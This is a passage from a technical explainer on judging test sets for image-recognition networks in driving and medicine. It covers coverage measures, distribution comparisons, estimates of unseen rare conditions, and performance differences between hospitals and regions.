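Three attributes with two levels each form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of levels, which makes 12 pairwise combinations. Each of the four images covers three of these, and no two images cover the same one, so two-way coverage is 100%. Three-way coverage is only 50%, because four of the eight full combinations are missing, including rain at night in the city. If the detector fails only on that combination, testing it on these images will not reveal the failure.

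The saving grows with the number of attributes. The example ODD allows 2,142 full combinations but only 246 pairs of levels, which a few dozen well-chosen images could cover. But one image per combination is weak evidence, since a detector can succeed on one dark, wet street and fail on the next. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) warns that testing each combination once may be inadequate for machine learning. Rabe's minimum number of items per scenario would help with this, but it would not help with attributes missing from the list.

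### Cells in a latent space

Latent coverage replaces the list of attributes with dimensions that a network learns from images. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder to turn each image into a code of $d$ numbers.
2. Divide each dimension into $k$ intervals containing equal numbers of training images, which gives $k^d$ cells.
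3. Encode the test images and divide the number of cells they reach by $k^d$.

In a demonstration with $d = 2$ and $k = 10$, 45 handwritten digits covered 34 of the 100 cells. Byun and his co-authors had deliberately left the digits 2 and 6 out of the set. Some of the images they decoded from points in empty cells showed these digits, so an engineer can see what is missing from the set.

The number of cells grows quickly with $d$. In the main experiments, $d$ was 7 and $k$ was 5 or 6, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A test set of 10,000 images could therefore reach at most 12.8% or 3.6% of them.

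For some of the autoencoders that Dola and her co-authors tried, a full grid would have about $10^{81}$ cells, so they instead count combinations of three dimensions at a time and ignore dimensions that carry almost no information about the image. They also exclude combinations that lie outside a shell containing 99.99% of the probability of codes. That probability comes from the Gaussian distribution that the autoencoder assumes, so it does not measure the share of operational inputs whose codes fall inside the shell.

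An experiment tested whether the score responds to variety, using artificial images of shapes with known sizes, positions and angles. In one case, a set with shapes from only the two smallest size ranges had 60.6% coverage. Adding about 12,000 images from a third size range raised coverage to 70.9%, while adding 221,000 more images from the original two ranges raised it only to 63.2%. Adding new variety had a larger effect than adding more of the same in 585 of 750 comparisons. The exception was rotation, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

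The absolute score means little, though. Dola and her co-authors chose 20 intervals per dimension so that none of the standard test sets would score above 80%. With fewer intervals, the same images would score higher. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same encoder and grid.

Latent codes can also help generate inputs that fill gaps in a test set. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, searched a latent space and produced thousands of realistic images on which even well-trained networks failed. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) used combinations of latent dimensions to generate rare inputs.

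### Whether coverage predicts failures

Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between latent coverage and the number of misclassified images. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because they built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of failures could fall. The number of images in each set would have had a similar correlation with the number of failures.

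In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) tested eight combinations of a network and an image dataset. They grouped similar misclassifications into "faults" and measured the share of these faults that random subsets of images revealed. Latent coverage again had rank correlations of at least 0.99 with this share, but the subsets varied in size, and larger subsets tend to have both more coverage and more failures.

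The relationship between coverage and faults also differed from network to network, so they fitted a separate curve for each. On new subsets, predictions from latent coverage were typically off by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.09 when they based predictions on how many slightly altered copies of the network the tests could expose. They conclude that none of these scores can directly replace the share of faults found.

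A fairer test compares sets of similar size. Byun and colleagues built sets of up to 10,000 images and measured the share of images on which the network failed. The ranges below cover three networks per collection. (For one CIFAR-10 network, the published figure for random selection is 1.1%, which looks like a misprint for 11% and does not appear here.)

| Image collection | Random selection | Latent coverage | Least certain images first |
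|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11–12% | 7–8% | 31–41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 11–12% | 25–43% |
| Udacity (steering from a dashboard camera) | 16–17% | 31–65% | 56–78% |

Selecting images for latent coverage found more failures than random selection only on Udacity, where the test images came from different surroundings than the training images. Choosing the images with the least certain predictions worked much better everywhere, and adding latent coverage to that method reduced the number of failures found for all nine networks. Latent coverage therefore seems more useful for finding gaps in a test set than for predicting how many failures the test set will reveal.

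Neuron coverage is an even poorer guide, because it depends on the network as much as on the images. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it as the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. With a threshold of 0.75, the same 10,000 MNIST images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

High neuron coverage does not show that a test set is thorough. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), it is easy to find a test set that activates every neuron, yet trivial changes to an image can still fool the network. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) cites research that found little correlation between neuron coverage and the quality of a test set. Byun and his co-authors report that in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada,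 Wang and colleagues, 2020), generated images with higher neuron coverage tended to look less natural and reveal fewer failures.

### Comparing the test set with operation

Coverage scores do not measure representativeness. Byun et al. checked how closely the labels in each set matched those in the training data. On Udacity, latent coverage raised the match score from 0.64 to about 0.8. But if the pool of test images had been a random sample of operational inputs, shifting its label mix towards that of the training data would have made it less representative.

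A two-sample test compares the test set directly with a sample of operational images. One version uses a kernel $k$, a function that gives a high value to similar images, to calculate the squared distance

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are operational images and $y$ and $y'$ are test images. If images resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set, the distance is large. In practice, engineers usually apply the kernel to latent codes.

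In the simplest case, $k$ is 1 for two images of the same condition and 0 otherwise, and the squared distance is $\sum_c (P(c)-Q(c))^2$. It is 0.485 for the balanced set and 0.0002 for the dry set. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, the engineer pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often the resulting distance is at least as large as the original. If images from the same trip are alike, whole trips have to stay together in each split.

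Another version trains a classifier to tell test images from operational ones and measures its accuracy on images held out from training. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50%, and the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}D$. This maximum is 78% for the balanced set and 50.5% for the dry set. An accuracy of 60% would mean that $D$ is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. The engineer can look at the images that the classifier identifies most confidently, which may reveal weather missing from the test set or just a different compression setting.

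A difference may exist even if neither test finds one. With 1,000 held-out images from each source, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Even the best possible classifier would detect that the dry set lacks night rain only about 12% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 62,000 held-out images in total. The kernel test has a similar limitation, since two random samples of 1,000 operational images would have an average squared distance of 0.00036, more than the dry set's 0.0002.

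Counting night-rain images would work much better here. The operational sample should contain about ten, and the dry set contains none. If night rain were equally common in both, the probability that all ten would come from the operational sample would be only about 1 in 1,000. The general tests miss this difference because the other 99% of the images add noise. But counting works only if someone thinks to look for night rain.

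More data does not help if the kernel or classifier does not detect the feature that differs. For example, an encoder may discard information about droplets on the lens.

A reviewer should therefore ask how large a difference between the distributions could still go undetected, because the same network's failure rates on two distributions can differ by as much as $D$. Even a $D$ of 0.01 allows a difference of one percentage point, which is more than four times the first operator's miss rate.

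### Weighting cells by their probability

Ordinary coverage gives a cell that occurs every minute the same weight as one that occurs once a year. Mass-weighted coverage adds up the operational probabilities of the tested cells instead:

$$M = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{tested}} P(c).$$

Suppose an input space has 1,000 cells, and two test sets reach different groups of them.

| Group of cells | Number | Total probability | Set from fleet recordings | Set designed for variety |
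|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 300 | 83% | Tested | Tested |
| Low sun ahead | 100 | 15% | Tested | Not tested |
| Rare combinations | 600 | 2% | Not tested | Tested |
| Cells reached | 1,000 | 100% | 400 | 900 |
| Mass-weighted coverage | | | 98% | 85% |

The set designed for variety reaches more than twice as many cells, but it leaves out 15% of the inputs the system will encounter. If the network failed on every input in the untested cells, the failure rate would rise by 15 percentage points. For the set from fleet recordings, the increase would be at most two points. That is still far too much for a claimed failure rate of 0.23%, and the 600 rare cells could include the most dangerous situations, so the engineer needs more tests with either set.

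The engineer can estimate mass-weighted coverage without a density model by drawing a separate random sample of operational images and counting how many fall into tested cells. If 980 of 1,000 do, the estimate is 98%, with an exact 95% interval of 96.9% to 98.8%. The sample has to be separate because every image in the test set falls into a tested cell by definition. Unfamiliar images in the sample that don't belong to any cell count as untested.

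A test set can have a high $M$ without being representative. The balanced set covers 100% of the probability, but its mix is very different from the mix in operation. A high $M$ also does not show that each cell has enough images. Counting a cell as tested only if it contains at least, say, 100 images gives a lower but more useful figure.

### Labelling conditions automatically

Measuring coverage of named conditions requires labels, and few teams can label a million frames by hand. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can label frames cheaply. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses them to recognise 232 concepts, including 96 kinds of scenery and 12 weather conditions. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) plans new recordings by comparing the defined ODD with the conditions already recorded. Automatic labels could speed up this comparison, but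 an incorrect label can hide a gap in coverage, so engineers need to know how often each label is wrong.

The labelling error rate varies widely between conditions. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of driving with lane-keeping systems, reports that GPT-4o's labels were over 95% accurate on more than 2,000 images that people had also labelled. Its weather labels include rain, dust and snow but not fog. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, on 800 frames from northern Europe. The model recognised light fog in 56 of 100 daytime frames and 9 of 100 night frames. The exact 95% confidence interval for the night rate is 4% to 16%.

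If an engineer used that model to count foggy nights, the estimate would be about 11 times too low before including any false alarms. False alarms can matter more for other rare conditions. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of night-rain images but also gives that label to 2% of all other images. If the true share of night-rain images is 1%, the model will label 0.95% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, of all images as night rain.

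The engineer can correct the reported share $o$ using

$$P = \frac{o - f}{s - f},$$

where $s$ is the proportion of night-rain images that the model recognises and $f$ is the proportion of other images that it labels incorrectly. With the exact error rates, this returns 1%. But if the 2% comes from 20 errors in 1,000 hand-checked images, its 95% interval is 1.2% to 3.1%, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to about 1.8%.

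Having people check random samples of the images with and without the night-rain label gives a more precise estimate, as it does when validating a detector of unfamiliar images. In this example, about a third of the night-rain labels would be correct. Checking 500 of them would show that correctly labeled night-rain images make up 0.95% of all images, give or take 0.12 percentage points. The sample of images without the label needs to be large because only about one in 2,000 of them would show night rain.

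## Rare conditions and the limits of data collection

Even perfect labels can't reveal conditions that a fleet has never recorded. The total probability of those conditions, called the missing mass, is the most they can add to the network's failure rate. Engineers can estimate the missing mass from recordings they already have, because a larger number of conditions that appear only once suggests a larger missing mass.

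### The Good–Turing estimate

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate is

$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent observations and $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose an engineer sorts 100,000 independent scenes into condition types and finds 250 types with a single scene each. The estimated missing mass is 0.25%, so about one future scene in 400 will show a type that the collection lacks. That is 250 times a failure target of 1 in 100,000.

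This works because the next scene from the fleet is in almost the same position as a scene picked at random from the 100,000 and compared with the others. The picked scene has exactly a 0.25% chance of being one of the 250 whose type appears nowhere else in the set.

The standard error is about $\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2}\,/\,n$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. If $N_2$ is 100, it is 0.02 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case mean squared error of about $0.61/n$, or a typical error of 0.25 percentage points with 100,000 scenes.

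When the missing mass (the total probability of conditions absent from the data) is tiny, even a small absolute error in estimating it can be relatively large. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution. For example, the Good-Turing estimate is zero if no condition appears exactly once in the data, even though a condition with a probability of 2 in 100,000 could easily be missing.

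The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer defines the types. If the only types are "day" and "night", nothing is missing and the estimate is 0%. If every distinguishable image counts as its own type, every scene is unique and the estimate is 100%. The engineer should choose the attributes that define the types before counting, and report them with the result.

### A named condition that never appears

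A simpler bound applies to a single condition chosen in advance, such as a horse on the road. If its probability is $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent scenes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 3 in 100,000 for the collection above.

The bound is weaker when it must hold for many absent conditions at once. For 95% confidence that the bounds on 1,000 such conditions all hold, each bound must be $9.9/n$. Labelling errors also weaken the bound. If the labelling model recognises only 9% of foggy night frames, like the one tested on northern European roads, the bound for that condition alone is $33/n$.

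### Frames from the same drive

Both calculations fail if $n$ counts video frames. Suppose the 100,000 scenes are 200 frames from each of 500 drives. Fog can last for a whole drive, so the collection contains only 500 chances to record it. If it never appears, the upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6% of drives, instead of 0.003%.

When frames are correlated, the Good–Turing estimate of how often unseen types will occur is too low, because a rare object usually stays in view for many frames and so few types appear exactly once. The remedy is to leave out each drive in turn and count its frames whose type appears in no other drive. Suppose that, in 100,000 frames, five types appear in a single frame each, while 30 types appear in only one drive each and account for 600 frames. The naive estimate is then 0.005%, and the better estimate is 0.6%, which is 120 times as high.

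Separate drives may not be independent. Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, warns that a power outage can put many robotaxis in unusual situations at the same time. For such events, the engineer should leave out whole days instead of drives.

### Why collection slows down

How quickly the missing mass falls depends on the tail of the distribution over conditions. In a light-tailed distribution, each condition might be half as common as the one before, with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability might be inversely proportional to the square of the condition's rank, giving 61%, 15%, 7% and so on. The table shows the average missing mass for each, which is about $1.44/n$ for the light tail and $0.69/\sqrt{n}$ for the heavy one.

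| Independent scenes | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.014% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | 0.0014% | 0.22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014% | 0.069% |
| Scenes needed to reach 0.001% | 144,000 | 4.8 billion |

After 100,000 scenes, the engineer would have seen about 17 types from the light-tailed list and 437 from the heavy-tailed one. Another 100,000 scenes would add about one light-tailed type and 180 heavy-tailed ones. In the heavy-tailed case, about half the types seen so far have appeared only once, however much data the engineer collects. If that share stays high as the collection grows, more driving is likely to help only slowly.

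In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) applies the same reasoning to fixing faults. He imagines driving a billion test miles in a vehicle that meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles.

| | Few surprises | Many surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different surprises | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Seen during the test | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
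| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Perhaps no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The example assumes that all surprises are equally common and that engineers fix each one perfectly after seeing it. His slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argues that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

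The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two cases because it uses the number of surprises that occur exactly once. With many different surprises, about 990 would occur exactly once in the billion miles, so the estimate would correctly predict nearly one new surprise per million miles. With few, almost none would occur exactly once, and the predicted rate would be close to zero.

Condition counts also stay useful longer than failure counts. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that any software update may invalidate earlier driving experience. An update can change how a vehicle responds to a fallen tree, but not how many fallen trees the fleet has already recorded.

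### A rule for when to stop

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, propose a stopping rule based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to complete a set. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each occurs.
2. Add a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and scale the other probabilities down to make room.
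3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws $S$ by which 95% of the simulations are complete. Stop collecting if the recordings contain more than $S$ scenarios and the new type has not appeared.

With $p_{\text{new}}$ at 0.001, the required number of draws, $S$, was 2,991 for a list of 15 motorway types and 3,001 for a list of 45. Both are close to $3/p_{\text{new}}$, because the hypothetical type was by far the rarest and determined the result. A list that included known types with probabilities as low as 0.0001 needed 46,007 draws. Simulation isn't really necessary, since the chance of drawing every type at least once in $S$ draws is approximately $\prod_j (1 - e^{-p_j S})$.

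Hauer and colleagues assume that scenarios are independent, and they invented three of their four frequency distributions. They also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains.

More fundamentally, the rule limits the probability of each unseen type but not their total probability. Suppose 10,000 types each have a probability of one in a million, so together they make up 1% of operation. A collection of 300,000 scenarios would satisfy the rule for $p_{\text{new}} = 0.00001$, but types making up 0.74% of operation would be missing. About 2,200 types would appear exactly once, so the problem would show up in the Good–Turing estimate.

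*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to categories that a neural network learned from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. With $p_{\text{new}}$ at 0.001, the required number of scenarios rose from 3,853 for 64 categories to 35,773 for 253. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the number of categories matters, contrary to Hauer and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because finer categories include rarer ones. When $p_{\text{new}}$ was 0.00001, lower than the probability of any known category, all three category lists required about 300,000 scenarios.

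The figures don't describe real traffic, because the data were balanced to make lane changes and lane keeping about equally common. The network also assigns every scenario to its nearest existing category, so this method can't discover a new kind of scenario unless it includes a category for "unlike anything seen before".

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main problem is that safety-critical events are rare and involve a vast number of variables, so ordinary data contain very little information about them. They do not consider the shape of the tail essential. They report that ordinary data often outnumber critical data by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

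Their theorem concerns training, in which a network learns by averaging gradients, the changes to its weights calculated from each scene. If ordinary scenes add noise but contribute nothing to the average, replacing their gradients with zero leaves the average unchanged and reduces its variance. If the squared gradients are also independent of whether a scene is critical, the variance falls by at least a factor of $1/P(B)$, where $P(B)$ is the share of critical scenes. When one scene in a million is critical, this factor is a million.

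Liu and Feng say the independence assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the weights are random, and that neither assumption has to hold exactly. The variance is inversely proportional to $P(B)$. They describe this as exponential growth with rarity because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

Their claim about the tail is reasonable for learning to handle a known kind of event, but it does not hold for predicting how much collecting more data will help. Koopman's two vehicles encounter surprises at the same rate before testing, and whether fixing problems over a billion miles will help depends only on the shape of the distribution.

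### Ways to obtain rare cases

The main remedies differ in whether they supply examples to test on, frequencies for the failure rate, or both.

| Method | Examples | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Searching fleet recordings | Yes, real ones | Only if the search's detection rate is known |
| Importance sampling in simulation | Yes, simulated ones | Yes, if the assumed input distribution is right |
| Extreme-value extrapolation | No | Yes, for extreme values of a measured quantity |
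| Learned world models | Yes, generated ones | Not without separate operational data |

Of these methods, only fleet searches produce real sensor data. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which looks for rare events by comparing the human driver's actions with those the software would have taken, but they found no published details. The results leave out an unknown number of events, as do clips saved only after hard braking.

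A second, independent search can help estimate how many cases the first one missed. Suppose a million hours of recordings contain overturned lorries, and an image search finds 40 of them. A search based on police reports finds 30, including 15 of the same ones. The image search found half of the lorries in the police reports, which suggests that it found about half of all the lorries and that the total is about 80. If both searches tend to miss lorries at night, the true total is higher.

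Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in a simulator and corrects for this with the weights $p/q$. For example, a normally distributed parameter exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about 3 times in 100,000. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 3.2 million ordinary simulations, but only about 450 if the simulator draws from a normal distribution centred on that threshold. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that a safety measure, such as the shortest time to collision, falls below a threshold in standard traffic.

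This precision depends on the assumed distribution. If the parameter instead followed a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability would be 56 times as high. The method also works poorly with many variables because, as Liu and Feng note in a 2022 preprint, the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with their number. Most such tests therefore use short scenes with few road users. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, instead model how imperfectly rational drivers behave. They report that their model can estimate rare-event probabilities and generate new traffic situations, but the accuracy of those probabilities depends on the underlying theory of behaviour.

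Extreme-value extrapolation fits a curve to the largest recorded values and extends it. Above a high threshold $u$, the usual formula is

$$P(X > u + y) = P(X > u)\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the heaviness of the tail. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the last factor becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Suppose 5% of cut-ins have a closing speed above 20 km/h and $\sigma$ is 5 km/h. The share above 50 km/h is then 1.2 in 10,000 if $\xi$ is 0 and 9.7 in 10,000 if it is 0.2. With 100 cut-ins above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is at least 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish the two.

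Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that a power law with one or two parameters describes the tail of both human and automated driving behaviour. They argue that existing models do not reproduce realistic collision rates largely because they represent such tails badly. If the result holds in other traffic, it would reduce the uncertainty in an extrapolation like this one, but a curve fitted to closing speeds cannot predict how often, for example, a horse appears on a motorway.

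Learned world models are networks trained on driving video to generate what the cameras would record next. They suit rare combinations of familiar things, such as Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At a fixed stop sign, a vehicle stops and then continues, but here it has to wait until the worker turns the sign. A model that has learned about signs, poles and workers separately might generate many versions of this scene, though these images need the same checks as other generated test images.

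The number of scenes a generative model produces does not show how common the situation is. An engineer who requests 1,000 scenes of horses on a motorway may get 1,000, whether that happens daily or once in ten years. Without such requests, the frequencies of generated situations come from the model's training video, and the model's design determines the probability of anything absent from that video. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) explains that every density estimate has to move some probability from observed to unobserved cases, which is called smoothing.

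Laplace's rule, which adds one to every count, shows how arbitrary smoothing can be. With 100,000 scenes and the 2,142 combinations in the example ODD, it gives each unseen combination a probability of about 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 combinations are unseen, their total probability is about 1%, simply because the list is long.

Rare examples may also fail to fix the problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

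### Whether unseen conditions cause failures

Missing mass differs from failure probability because an input can be new to the collection without affecting the system's performance. For example, a purple lorry or an unusual bridge may make no difference to a pedestrian detector. This is a fair objection to counting every new type as a danger, but it doesn't apply to Koopman's example, which counts only unsafe surprises.

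The reply needs evidence about how often the network fails in unseen conditions. If the missing mass is 0.25% and the target is 1 in 100,000, that failure rate has to be below 0.4%, even if the network never fails in familiar conditions. The first operator's detector misses 0.1% of objects by day and 1% on dry nights, so unseen conditions would have to be easier for it than an ordinary dry night. But unseen conditions can be harder. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

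As an inexpensive first test, engineers can remove the 250 scenes whose types appeared only once from the training data, retrain the network and test it on them. Any failures would count against the claim that new conditions are harmless. If the network has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2%, which still allows unseen conditions to add 3 failures per 100,000 scenes. Types that have never appeared tend to be rarer than these 250 and may be harder for the network.

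Engineers can get stronger evidence by freezing the network and the list of known types, then collecting new operational data. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on previously unseen types is below 0.4%, they need the network to handle about 750 scenes of those types without a failure. If one scene in 400 is of an unseen type, finding that many takes about 300,000 independent scenes, as many as testing the overall target directly. Engineers would avoid most of the labelling if they could reliably recognise a new type, but they would still have to do the same amount of driving.

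## Differences between sites, regions and periods

Recording more driving in one city improves the estimate for that city, but not necessarily for other cities. A system used in many hospitals, cities or airports encounters many input distributions, and their average may describe none of them. For example, the coach spent 3% of its time in rain and the van, which had the same ODD, spent 34%, so the average of 18.5% is badly wrong for both.

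Sites can differ in how often each situation occurs, in how their equipment turns a situation into an image, and in which label is correct for a given image. Weighting test results by condition corrects only for the first of these differences.

| What differs | In hospitals | On roads | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of situations | More patients with pneumonia | More rain | New weights for the old test results |
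| Sensors and procedures | Another scanner or tissue stain | A lidar with fewer beams | Tests with that equipment |
| Correct label for an input | A looser rule for recording pneumonia | Longer cars behind a similar-looking rear | New labels |

Li and colleagues use the common term "covariate shift" for changes that preserve the label in their critique of detectors for unfamiliar images. The term covers both a new scanner and a new mix of patients, so readers cannot tell from a report of covariate shift whether reweighting will help.

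### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early and influential test of the problem using 158,323 chest X-rays. They trained networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both, and kept images from a network of Indiana hospitals as an outside test. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing images with pneumonia from those without.

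| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. In the pooled test set, about nine in ten images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of those without it came from NIH. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

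The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana makes pooling look worse than it was, because the other two networks scored even lower there. A second experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence of harm. They built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but divided those cases differently between the two hospitals. With 5% at each hospital, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the size of that fall is uncertain, but the gap between the two results is clear.

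Reweighting Mount Sinai's results to predict NIH's would fail for two reasons. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two hospitals used, so the same image could have different correct labels at different hospitals. The NIH and Mount Sinai image distributions also hardly overlap. A network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of their images, which puts the total variation distance between the two distributions above 0.999. Nearly all weights based on the images would therefore be close to zero or enormous. The lack of overlap does not prove that the error rates differ, because some of the clues that identify the hospital, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, have nothing to do with disease.

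The distribution of images varied even within Mount Sinai. Its wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency images. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images.

### Tissue slides and brain scans

In pathology, tissue slide preparation adds further differences. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing networks in new places, includes a task of detecting tumours in small patches of lymph node. Accuracy was 93.2% at the three hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% at another hospital. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), both test sets were half tumour and half normal, so the frequency of tumours cannot explain the drop. But the 85,054 patches from the new hospital came from only ten slides, and a single new hospital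 is little evidence of how much hospitals vary.

Newer studies examine foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images and then adapted by developers for particular diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the codes of ten such models revealed the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every model. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute whose researchers took part, describes a clearly malignant patch that a model classified as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

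Kömen and colleagues measure the problem with a robustness index. For each image, they find the images with the most similar codes, then count those of the same tissue class from other hospitals ($SO$) and those of other classes from the same hospital ($OS$). The index is $SO/(SO+OS)$, and the best possible score is 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites scores of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models, and adds that correcting both the colours and the codes did not eliminate the performance loss between centres.

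*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of equipment. It uses 91 slide images that show matching tissue under every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. Training seven models to give matching patches similar codes raised their index from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers used the index to decide when to stop training. However, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar average rise, from 0.72 to 0.87, for ten models. Neither index is an error rate, and the predicted probabilities of several of the seven models became less accurate.

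Differences in equipment can also look like regional differences. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) notes that some scanner brands dominate in certain regions, such as Hamamatsu in Asia. An engineer who compares images from different continents without recording the scanner could attribute the scanner's effect to the patients.

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports the largest of the recent multi-site tests, which ran 41 models for outlining brain tumours at 32 institutions on six continents. Results were good at most sites and poor at several. The top-ranked model sometimes failed even at institutions that had supplied training data.

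Performance does not always drop much at a new site. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* tested a detector of bleeding in the brain on scans from an emergency centre in Iraq, where the patients were younger than in the training data, and still found an AUROC of 0.960. However, the detector missed 23% of the positive cases at the default threshold. A network can rank a new site's images well and still need a different threshold there. Performance can also differ between outside sites. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, which uses patient records instead of images, the AUROC for detecting current injury was 0.82 to 0.91 at one outside site and about 0.96 at another.

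### Car detectors in Germany and the United States

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar-based car detectors on one driving dataset and tested them on another, using five datasets in all. The datasets included KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather, and Waymo's, recorded in three places in the western United States. The table shows average precision on Waymo's data for unobstructed cars within 30 metres. A detection counts only if the predicted and true 3D boxes overlap by more than 70% of their combined volume.

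| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI | 11.9 |
| Same, with the average size difference added to each predicted box | 16.2 |
| Same, after more training on KITTI cars resized to the American average | 53.3 |
| Same, after more training on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Same, with each detected car's box given its true size | 77.1 |
| Trained on Waymo | 85.3 |

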